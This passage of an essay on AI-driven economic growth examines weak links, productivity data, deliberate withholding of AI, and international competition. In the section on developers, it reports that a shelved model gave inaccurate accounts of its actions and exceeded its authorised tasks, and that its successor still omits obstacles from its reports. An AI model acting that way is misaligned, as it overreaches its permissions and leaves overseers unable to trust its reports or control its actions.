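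Computers in space would need large radiators as well as solar panels, since there is no air or water to carry heat away. A flat radiator at room temperature sheds about 900 watts per square metre, counting both sides. A one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiator and about three square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency.

Launching this equipment from Earth would be practical only on a small scale. Suppose the panels, radiators and computers together weighed one kilogram for every 100 watts, which would be light by today's standards. Equipment for 10^16 watts would then weigh 100 billion tonnes, while rockets now lift a few thousand tonnes a year. Most of the material would have to come from the Moon or asteroids, and machines there would have to mine it, refine it and make it into equipment, including parts for more machines. Nobody has built even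 a small version of such an industry. The American tables can't be used to estimate how fast it would grow, because every process they cover relies on the Earth's air, water and existing suppliers.

Expanding into space, if it worked, would allow far more growth than staying on Earth. Forethought estimates that solar power elsewhere in the solar system could increase energy capture another billionfold, which is about 30 more doublings. At one doubling a year, growth would reach that limit in about three decades.

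## Could a few tasks that machines cannot do hold everything back?

The growth rates in earlier sections assume that machines can do every task in production. Suppose they could do almost all of them, but people still had to wire every switchboard. Once all the electricians were busy, the economy could not finish more factories by adding steel, concrete or robots. A task like this is a weak link. It stays slow or scarce, and it limits total output because other tasks can't replace it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford's business school, Jones (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where one faulty seal destroyed the whole shuttle.

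A few tasks that machines cannot do could eventually hold growth down to the pace at which people get better at them. Before then, output might rise by a fifth or several hundredfold, depending on how much work is left for people, how essential that work is and whether other workers can move into it.

### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links affect prices as well as quantities. Suppose a factory worker and a nurse both earn $30 an hour, and better machines double what the factory worker makes in an hour. Factories can now pay $60 without raising their prices. Hospitals have to raise pay too or lose their nurses, although each nurse cares for no more patients than before. Nursing then costs twice as much relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, adds that people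 with higher incomes tend to spend a larger share on services, which helps to replace jobs that machines have taken.

The other side of cost disease is that an input that improves quickly can take a shrinking share of income, as computing has. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computing equipment's share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because prices fell faster than use grew. Economists would expect this if computing is a poor substitute for other inputs (an elasticity of substitution below one). New uses can push spending up again, at least for a while, as the recent boom in AI computing has done.

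### How high is the ceiling?

Suppose machines do tasks that account for 95% of costs, people do the other 5%, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If machine input rises to M times its present level while human input stays the same, output rises to this multiple of its present level:

output = 1 / (0.95 / M + 0.05)

Multiplying machine input by ten raises output to 1 / 0.145, or about 6.9 times its present level. As M grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output approaches a ceiling of 1 / 0.05, or 20 times its present level.

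An economy that grew 20-fold in ten years would still have averaged 35% growth a year, which is above the usual threshold for explosive growth. The table shows what happens if machine input doubles every year.

| Years | Machine input | Output | Growth in that year | Share of spending on people's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.9 times | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 8 times | 5.9 times | 70% | 30% |
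| 5 | 32 times | 12.5 times | 37% | 63% |
| 7 | 128 times | 17.4 times | 13% | 87% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 19.6 times | 2% | 98% |

Growth is explosive for five years and then fades quickly. By the tenth year, nearly all spending goes to the few tasks that people do, an extreme form of the cost disease.

The table assumes that machines can keep building machines without help. If machine-making had the same weak link as everything else, the stock of machines could grow only as fast as output allowed. Starting from the same rate and ignoring wear, output would then reach about 15 times today's level after ten years, an average growth rate of 31% a year.

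A lower elasticity makes a much bigger difference. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for how readily machines and workers replace each other overall, and argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower. At 0.3, unlimited machine input would raise output only 3.6-fold. Spread over ten years, that is about 14% a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but not explosive.

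### Where freed workers could go

These ceilings are based on a fixed amount of human work on the remaining tasks. Binder objects that when machines take over a task, the people who did it can move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold without more workers.

His figure is the ceiling when inputs can't replace one another at all, and any substitution raises it. If people start out doing every task and machines then take over 95% of the work, moving everyone into the remaining 5% multiplies the labour there by 20. Unlimited machine input could then raise output 72-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, or 400-fold at 0.5.

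Weak links look more restrictive than they are when a calculation leaves out what displaced workers could do in other jobs. Jones and Tonetti assume that office work accounts for a third of GDP, and calculate that output would rise by less than a fifth if machines did all of it with unlimited productivity. But they hold the output of every other task fixed, so the displaced office workers add nothing elsewhere. If those workers moved into the other jobs that people do and doubled the labour there, the same formula would give a rise of nearly half.

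Binder's argument works better for tasks that many people can learn quickly, such as loading parts or pulling cables, than for jobs that take years of training. An economy that doubled every year would grow 20-fold in a little over four years, so nearly the whole workforce would have to change jobs in that time. If only a few thousand specialists could do the remaining task, such as adjusting a lithography machine, accountants whose work had been automated would not help much. Binder also expects AI developers to have automated the last tasks by the time the economy has grown 20-fold, which is plausible, but his growth calculations can't show it.

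### Factory tasks and human services

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Of these, a steelworks or robot factory would need only the rewiring and perhaps the negotiating. If people kept doing the others forever, factories could still double their output every year.

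Binder's earlier point about doctors and babysitters therefore holds for any service that factories don't need, however expensive it becomes. Jones and Tonetti are right about tasks that production needs, as long as machines can't do them and too few people can.

GDP is different because it includes services as well as factory output. The table above can also describe an economy in which the 95% is manufactured goods and the 5% is care, teaching and entertainment that customers want only from people. In the tenth year factories still double their production, but real GDP grows by 2%, because 98% of spending goes on services whose quantity has not changed. If these services took 20% of spending at the start, GDP could never rise more than fivefold, however much the factories made.

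Much therefore depends on whether people would accept machines in these roles. Erdil and Besiroglu think objections based on a preference for human work often don't take seriously the possibility of AI that could flexibly replace people across a wide range of tasks. Many sick people might prefer a patient, skilled robot to an exhausted nurse. But people already pay to watch human chess players even though computers can beat them, so some demand for human work would probably survive.

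### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how weak links have shaped American growth since 1950. In their model a firm gives a task to machines once they can do it as cheaply as people. At that moment the switch saves nothing, because the two costs are equal. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do:

productivity growth = people's improvement and other sources + capital share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

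For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

On this estimate, machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. Official statistics count better education separately, which helps explain why the contribution from people is so small. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a graduate today, working without a computer, would not write a much better essay than a graduate in 1950.

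They then imagine that firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines kept improving at their historical rate. At least 87% of the productivity growth since then disappears. The tasks machines already did become so cheap that capital's share of income falls to almost nothing, compared with 42% in reality, and further improvements to the machines hardly matter. Most growth therefore came from using machines for more kinds of work rather than from better machines for the same work.

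The weakest part of the calculation is the measure of automation, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate the share that machines did in each period. For private business, the estimated share rises from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

If automation was actually half as fast, the machines' advantage over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the results table has no figure for the freezing experiment. The result also depends on the elasticity. At 0.1 the freeze eliminates at least 57% of productivity growth, and at 0.5 it eliminates 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the measurement many times, which will test whether the tool's answers are consistent but not whether they are correct.

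### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Automation produces more ideas, which improve the machines, which then take over more tasks, including research. Machines throughout the economy improve at the rate seen in American business as a whole in one simulation, and at the rate seen in the computer industry in the other. In the computer industry, machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

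With the historical rate, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. With the computer industry's rate, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures are from the March 2026 version. The slides for Jones's talk in May have slightly faster growth in the historical case. In the computer industry case, growth is much faster, at 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, a rate that would double income in less than six years.

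Jones and Tonetti run each simulation under three assumptions about the distant future: that machines eventually do everything, that people always keep 3% of tasks, and that people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the historical case, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. So whether there are tasks that machines can never do matters much less this century than how quickly machines take over the rest.

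In the slow simulation, growth eventually approaches 19% a year if people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, but the economy takes a very long time to get there. Its feedback from ideas to machines is too weak to make growth explode. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that machines can do all the work from the start. In their model, the feedback is strong enough for growth to accelerate even if doubling all the machines raises output by only 60%, because automated research makes up the difference.

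Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to one of Jones's talks, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Its author thinks robots will match people at general physical work around the end of this decade. After that, the remaining weak links would be things like energy, and the elasticity between people's tasks and machines' tasks would no longer matter. He also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

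The point about the elasticity is correct. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth explodes once machines do every task. The date is much harder to defend. The blogger bases it largely on AI's rapid improvement at computer tasks, and claims that the pattern carries over to physical work. But in the factory and household trials described earlier, robots were mostly slower than people and often needed help.

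Other models suggest that weak links might not last. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at a task as they collect data on it. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms put relatively more capital into the tasks with the least data, because those are holding back the rest. The extra capital generates data, the machines improve, and automation keeps spreading. For example, a robot maker might pay for thousands of hours of practice at wiring because wiring delays its factories. This process would not help with a task that machines can't practise at all. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues have also built a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

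### What the productivity data show

AI has had little visible effect on national productivity so far, and the available statistics are poorly suited to detecting one. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, compare American industries that use AI heavily with those that don't. They work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates American GDP. In their main comparison, which dates widespread interest in AI from 2022, productivity grew faster after 2021 in the industries that used AI most. The result is less robust under other assumptions about timing.

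AI probably explains little of the difference. Only 5.2% of companies reported using AI in production in 2022, and 4.4% in 2023. In 2022 an industry ranked in the top quarter if about 7% of its companies used AI, so most companies in the "AI-intensive" industries did not use it. These industries, which include information and professional services, may have pulled ahead for other reasons. The data also end in 2023, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own.

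Highfill and Samuels describe how slowly the effect of computers became visible. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were missing from the productivity statistics. Economists took about 13 years to agree that producing computers and investing in them accounted for over a quarter of American growth. Part of the delay arose because the government did not count software as investment until 1999. AI is similarly hard to measure because companies often get it free or bundled with other products.

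Experiments on single tasks find much larger effects. Rinehart describes one in which 453 professionals did writing tasks from their own occupations, half of them with ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. But if writing takes up a quarter of someone's job, saving 40% of that time frees 10% of their working week. The firm then produces more only if they have something useful to do with the free time and their colleagues can keep up.

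In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, with higher pay. Reading scans is only part of their job, so automating it can make the rest more valuable. But Jones expects taxi drivers' wages to fall if a machine can do their whole job.

### Why growth forecasts differ

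Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Estimates this low usually come from multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. If firms used AI for 5% of all work by value and it cut the cost of that work by 15%, productivity would rise by

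0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%

over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* explains why both numbers are small in such estimates. Firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and the evidence on savings comes mostly from easy ones, so the savings on harder tasks should be smaller.

Both numbers could change a lot as AI improves. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 points a year, at least seven times his figure. Binder complains that the low estimate essentially assumes AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level for ten years. That criticism is fair if anyone uses the estimate to predict what more capable AI would do. The estimate may be about right for what the AI of 2023 could add to GDP, but it doesn't cover full automation.

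*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) sides with the economists. It draws on an article in which Jones accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects them to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. In the abstract of a related paper, Jones writes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

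AI researchers Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. They considered nine objections and found none decisive. They complain that many objections come without numbers, so nobody can tell how much growth a given bottleneck would still allow. Jones and Tonetti have since estimated the effect of weak links, but their results depend on an uncertain elasticity and a chatbot's estimate of past automation. Davidson earlier estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

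Rinehart is more sceptical. He expects someone to develop artificial general intelligence within his lifetime, but calls explosive growth science fiction because it would require businesses and consumers to adapt almost instantly. He is right that adaptation takes time, but fast growth does not require it to be instant. In Binder's model, which includes construction delays, the first doubling takes several years.

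Erdil and Besiroglu's odds are also for growth in measured output, whereas Binder's figures are for physical output. Someone could therefore accept Binder's doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy and still think 30% GDP growth unlikely.

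## Why might AI and robot labour be withheld on purpose?

The growth rates so far assume that owners put every useful machine to work, but some owners may deliberately hold back AI or robots that would work. This withholding differs from a shortage because making more machines would not end it. More robot factories would help a warehouse owner who can't get robots because they are sold out, but not one who leaves robots switched off because an insurer objects.

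Developers, employers, workers, governments and voters can all withhold machines. They may delay deployment, narrow it to certain users and uses, or prevent it. Even a delay is expensive if the economy could otherwise grow quickly. If growth that would double output every T years starts D years late, then for as long as it lasts, output is lower than it would have been by a fraction of

1 − 2^(−D/T)

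| Length of delay | Economy doubles in 23 years | Doubles in 2 years | Doubles in 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 0.5% | 6% | 11% |
| One year | 3% | 29% | 50% |
| Four years (a typical electoral term) | 11% | 75% | 94% |
| Six years (a recent dockworkers' contract) | 17% | 88% | 98% |

These are losses if the whole economy has to wait. Most actual decisions hold up only one product, company or place.

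### Developers who judge a system unsafe

A developer that releases a harmful system risks lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has held systems back several times. In 2019 it feared that people would misuse its text generator GPT-2, so it waited nine months before releasing the full version.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

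OpenAI scrapped one release but put out a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had also paused training of its most capable systems after security incidents during testing, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

The newer model still has a related fault. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that it omits obstacles it met from descriptions of its work more often than GPT-6 Astra does, and that OpenAI is investigating why. GPT-6 Astra is the earlier released model, not the shelved one, so this comparison doesn't show how much OpenAI fixed in those two months.

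An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product. Waiting therefore served OpenAI's commercial interest as well as its safety policy, so the decision is weak evidence of what a developer would do with a dangerous system that worked exactly as customers wanted.

OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities come close to withholding useful AI labour on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Security teams would pay for this, but so would criminals. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It then offered the model to selected organisations and soon afterwards to paying users (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026),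 but at first gave only a small group of testers the most advanced security features. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also stop some businesses and agencies from fixing their own weaknesses (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

OpenAI has kept this narrower form of access since then. In November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model for finding and fixing security flaws, which only a small number of approved customers could use at first (Shao 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). GPT-6.2 Astra came with tighter restrictions than GPT-6 Astra. In one internal test it took control of the target software in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the older model, yet Infobae reports that it is less useful for the security work that OpenAI permits. Capability tests may therefore overstate what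 customers can get AI to do.

### Keeping a system for internal use

A developer might also keep a safe system to itself because using it earns more than selling access. Suppose customers would pay $10 billion a year for access, but the same chips could instead bring the developer's next model forward by six months. If that model would earn $30 billion a year, internal use is worth $15 billion. Selling access also helps rivals, who can use the system for their own research or train models on its answers (distillation).

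A robot maker could face a similar choice. Binder's $30,000 robot does about $263,000 worth of work in a year. A maker that sold robots for little more than they cost to make would give most of that gain to its customers, so it might prefer to keep the robots and sell what they produce. The robots would still be working, and physical output could even grow faster if the maker used them to build more robots, but the maker would own much more of that output.

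Developers use their systems before customers can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage from external release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI was already using both new models internally. He quotes the company's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to reach the "High" level for self-improvement, OpenAI's measure of how much a model can contribute to developing AI. That description doesn't rule out an unreleased model having reached the level earlier. According to Rai, Jain told reporters that OpenAI holds models it releases to users to a particularly high standard, which suggests that a model unfit for customers might still be good enough for staff.

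All this is evidence that developers give themselves a head start, but not that they hold systems back for profit. GPT-6.2 Astra can help with AI research, so it would have been an obvious model to hold back, but OpenAI released it and charged developers 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also took steps against distillation, so it evidently saw the danger of copying and still chose to sell. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting hard for business customers. Sales help to pay for chips, and a developer that stopped selling would need investors to replace the money. The case for internal use would be stronger if AI could do most research without people, because each extra chip would then speed up the developer's own progress more.

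### Employers who worry about mistakes

A machine can save money in an ordinary year and still be a bad investment because of rare, expensive accidents. Suppose a robot costs $60,000 a year less than a worker, and a serious accident would cost the employer $10 million. If the yearly chance of an accident is 1% with the robot and 0.2% with the worker, the robot raises the expected cost of accidents by

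(0.01 − 0.002) × $10 million = $80,000

and the employer is better off without it. If the robot's risk falls to 0.5%, the extra cost is only $30,000 and the robot is worth having. Liability of this kind delays deployment until machines become safer, or until a manufacturer or insurer agrees to bear the risk. The delay may be longest for new kinds of work, because nobody has enough accident data to set a price for insurance.

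The law on liability for AI mistakes is still developing. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about a discounted fare. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but copies of an AI system share the same faults, so a chatbot could mislead thousands of people before anyone notices, far more than a mistaken clerk at one desk would.

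Poor quality can also lead an employer to cut back on AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, gave much of its customer service work to AI, then began recruiting people for it again in 2025. Its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna still used AI for routine questions.

Some customers may prefer a person no matter how well the machine works. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman doubts that this preference would be as strong as people expect. A robot nanny, for example, could care for a child day and night, draw on experience with millions of other children and forget anything confidential. Human care would also seem expensive by comparison. When people earn similar wages, a parent has to work about an hour to pay for an hour of a nanny's time. Few parents would look after another family's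 child all day to pay for a human nanny who is worse than the robot.

This argument is persuasive for services that people buy for the results. It is weaker where customers are partly paying for a relationship with a person. Parents might also distrust robots with childcare for years, even if the robots had an excellent record. But such preferences would hold back GDP more than physical output.

### Workers and licensed professions

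Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Their new contract, which runs until September 2030, bars fully automated equipment and restricts how employers introduce other new technology. Each dockworker could lose a whole income to automation, while each buyer of imported goods would save very little from it, so the dockworkers had a much stronger reason to fight. The dockworkers could also stop a large part of the country's trade by striking.

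The contract limits automation, but ports can still expand by hiring more people. The limits would matter much more in a fast-growing economy. If output doubled every year, it would grow 64-fold in six years, and ports handling 64 times as much cargo with the same methods would need about 64 times as many dockworkers.

Employers can sometimes buy workers' consent to automation. In 1960, dockworkers on the US West Coast accepted labour-saving machinery in return for guaranteed earnings and money for early retirement. If robot labour costs 8% of the present wage, as Binder estimates, an employer could pay a displaced worker half the old wage indefinitely and still save 42% of it.

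Dockworkers' protection depends on a contract with their employers, but truck drivers have sought theirs through legislation. In 2023 California's legislature passed a Teamsters-backed bill that required a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks. The governor vetoed it, and vetoed a similar bill the following year.

Licensing also gives professions power, because it protects the public from incompetent practitioners and practitioners from competition. A 2025 Illinois law prohibits AI from providing therapy but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work. In 2023, DoNotPay planned to have AI advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, but dropped the plan after bar officials warned its founder that he could face prosecution. Rules like these limit what AI may do without a professional but still let professionals use it.

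Licences for engineers and electricians matter more for physical growth than licences for therapists. American states require a licensed engineer to approve the plans for many structures. If reviewing a factory's design takes 40 hours, an engineer working 2,000 hours a year can approve 50 factories a year. At that rate, engineers could keep up with the first few doublings, and firms could save time by reusing approved designs. But if the economy kept doubling every year, it would eventually run out of engineers unless the law allowed machines to approve plans too.

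### Safety rules and permits

Factories usually keep industrial robots behind fences or make them stop when someone comes near. These precautions are harder to apply to a two-legged robot, because cutting its power can make it fall over. A factory with no people inside would avoid much of the problem. Workplace safety law may therefore slow the use of robots alongside people more than it slows full automation.

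People can't be excluded from streets and homes in this way. In 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a taxi company owned by General Motors, after a serious accident in San Francisco. The suspension helped end Cruise's taxi service, which General Motors stopped funding the following year. Waymo, a competitor, continued to carry passengers in driverless taxis in the city.

Safety rules can also keep a technology out of use by making it expensive. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that this happened to nuclear power, which safety requirements made uncompetitive in most places although it was already much safer than fossil fuels. He considers it a weak precedent for AI, partly because cheap nuclear electricity would have made a country only slightly richer, whereas an automated economy could multiply its income many times. The larger gain would certainly give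 officials more reason to allow automation. But voters tend to blame officials more readily for accidents than for missed growth, and the same would be true of robot accidents.

Slow permits would hold back growth less than a ban, but they could still lengthen each doubling. Suppose factories produce equipment worth as much as their own equipment every year, and new ones take six months to build. By the earlier formula for construction lags, the economy doubles every 12 months. If firms also had to hold the money and materials for each factory for a year while they waited for a permit, it would double every 17 months. Permits would add less delay if firms could apply before they had the money. Keeping plants to their present working hours would have a smaller effect, adding about four months to Binder's main doubling time.

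### Data centres and export controls

Residents may oppose a data centre planned nearby because they expect noise, heavy water use or higher electricity bills, and few permanent jobs in return. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large project, and the developer then pursued it outside the city. Local opposition mostly delays data centres or moves them elsewhere.

A decision by a whole state is harder to avoid. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, which delays new ones while existing ones keep running. Such a pause is partly withholding and partly a response to shortage, because power stations and lines are limited but officials still choose who may connect and when. Every industry in a fully automated economy would depend on data centres, so restricting them could slow growth far out of proportion to their small share of output.

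Export controls limit which countries can get a technology without stopping its use everywhere. Governments impose them mainly to keep rivals from gaining military advantages. Days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the United States temporarily restricted its export, which delayed foreign access. Binder mentions the restriction in an example of how strong AI's hacking abilities have become. The Dutch government has gone further with chipmaking equipment and has never allowed ASML to ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. Such controls reduce world growth most when they keep equipment from countries that could have built factories quickly.

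Binder has no doubt that regulation will slow deployment, but he thinks stopping deployment entirely would be very hard, mainly because other places could go ahead.

### Voters and the speed of change

People who live on wages have a reason to vote against machines that would replace them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman replies that governments already redistribute a significant share of output. If output rose a hundredfold and governments kept redistributing the same share, people without jobs would be far richer than most workers are today.

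That depends on governments continuing to care what people want. Binder argues that rulers have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Machines could take over both roles, and rulers who live on oil revenue already find it easy to ignore people they don't need. Voters could reasonably demand a share in the machines, or legal guarantees of income, before they allowed full automation, because they would have less bargaining power afterwards.

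Growing wealth might also make people more cautious. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, suggests that safety is something of a luxury good. People whose incomes had risen 10- or 100-fold in a few years would have more to lose, and might prefer to give up some income for a slower, safer transition.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a person's life is now worth six units of wellbeing and another doubling of income would add one. Someone who weighs the doubling against a risk p of losing everything should accept it only if

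(1 − p) × 7 ≥ 6

which means a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. If every doubling adds one unit, then after ten doublings life is worth 16 units and the highest acceptable risk is one in 17, or 6%. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, the limit after ten doublings falls to about 0.01%. How cautious people become therefore depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making them happier. Slowing down should also be easier to accept than stopping, because people would still get the next doubling, only later.

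Shulman agrees that people might want to slow down, but doubts that they would restrict growth drastically. He expects that many would want growth to continue if they knew that a little more of it would soon cure deadly diseases. People who were already ill would lose most from waiting.

Nuclear power shows that voters in rich countries will sometimes give up a useful technology. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, public opposition led Germany to decide to close all its reactors, and it shut the last three in 2023. Opposition also led Japan to shut its reactors down, though it later restarted some of them. Shulman considers both responses overreactions because coal plants routinely cause more harm.

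People could object to the speed of growth. Shulman says that with fixed elections every four or five years, so much would change between votes that it would be as if a British prime minister elected in 1800 were still in office today. An economy that doubled every year would grow 16-fold over a four-year term. If it doubled every month, it would reach Shulman's limit on the energy available on Earth in less than a year, before most voters could respond. He suggests that even people who strongly favour growth might accept doubling every year instead of every month, to allow more time to deal with new weapons, AI systems that escape control and shifts in power between countries.

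International agreements also take time. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is often cited as a fast and successful treaty, but it took almost 16 months to enter into force after it was signed in September 1987. In that time, an economy that doubled every year would grow to about two and a half times its original size. Governments that wanted an agreed limit on growth would therefore need to negotiate most of it before the fast growth began, when they would know least about the dangers.

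## Would restraint last if others went ahead?

Binder and Shulman both argue that restraint would be unstable because a government can't keep robots out of other countries' factories. Countries that went ahead would become so much richer and better armed that the others would probably follow.

### Why someone might say yes

Binder argues that if one American state bans the robots, investors will build their factories in another state, which will collect the gains. Between countries, military power is also at stake. If the United States refuses to automate and China does not, China will soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would not be enough, because they would also have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI.

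In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman describes regulatory havens, places that permit what others restrict. The United Arab Emirates built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi partly by offering businesses a favourable environment, and he expects it would accept automated factories if they could multiply its income a hundredfold. He concedes that rich places often block construction, as in New York and San Francisco, where homes sell for several times what they cost to build. But a city would gain far less from allowing more flats than from full automation. A haven could also sell to the rest of the world and later expand into the oceans and space, so bans elsewhere would not cap its growth.

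A small haven would need time and outside help. Suppose foreign investors sent it machinery worth 0.1% of world output every year. By the earlier formula for a small automated sector, it would take about twelve and a half years to produce as much as the whole world does now. If they sent 1% a year, it would take almost nine. At first it would depend on foreign machine tools and chips, which suppliers could refuse to sell. The argument is therefore much stronger for a country like China, which makes most of its own machinery, than for a small state with money and permissive laws.

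### How much is a head start worth?

If two equal economies double every T years and one starts D years before the other, the leader's output is larger by a factor of

2^(D/T)

If output doubles every year, a two-year delay leaves the latecomer with a quarter of the leader's output. If it doubles every month, a one-year delay leaves the leader with 2^12, or 4,096, times the latecomer's output, though doubling that fast would require technology that nobody has built.

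Even yearly doubling starts only after the switch from today's economy. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take four years, the second two, and each later one a year.

| Years after the leader starts | Leader's output | Lead over a country two years behind | Lead over a country four years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
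| 6 | 4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 8 | 16 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 4 times | 16 times |

The fourfold gap takes eight years to appear. For the first four years, the leader produces only 1.4 times as much as a country two years behind, which is about the current ratio of American to Chinese GDP at market exchange rates. A cautious government could therefore wait a year or two to see how automation went elsewhere. If it waited until the leader's output had doubled, the gap would eventually reach 16-fold.

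Total output may understate the early military danger. In Binder's model, machinery and metals double within months, and a government could use them to make weapons instead of factories. But a latecomer might catch up faster than the table implies by buying or copying the leader's machines.

Forethought's podcast on AI and the physical world raises the possibility that twice a rival's GDP could be equivalent to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Shulman gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with guided weapons suffered hundreds of times fewer casualties than Iraq. But an economy that doubles by copying its factories just makes twice as many of the same weapons. To gain a 30-year lead in technology, it would also have to put its extra resources into research.

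### Nuclear power, crops and weapons

Regulation has held back some useful technologies, including nuclear power, but Shulman calls nuclear power a weak precedent for holding back robots because it offered only modest gains. The same reason applies to genetically modified crops. He adds that a few adopters could not capture most of the worldwide benefit of either technology.

France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, which gave it fairly cheap power and cleaner air. But France could not supply the world, because power lines can carry electricity only a limited distance and nobody had built the infrastructure to export the energy as hydrogen or liquid fuel. Countries without reactors did not become defenceless either. So each country could restrict nuclear power without a treaty and without much fear of what its neighbours would do.

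Shulman makes the same argument about modified crops, but here it is less convincing. Farmers who planted them gained easier control of weeds and pests, and crops are much easier to export than electricity. European countries grow very few modified crops but import large amounts of modified soya to feed their animals, much as countries that held back on robots might import goods from a robot haven. Growers abroad could not take over world farming because each country has limited suitable land, but robot factories could expand much further before they ran out of space.

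Nuclear weapons could deter an attack by a major power, which nothing else could do. Even a small arsenal protects its owner and can protect allies, so a few adopters could get this benefit. The major powers either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them. Shulman expects automated industry to create some of the same military pressure, along with economic gains far larger than those of nuclear power.

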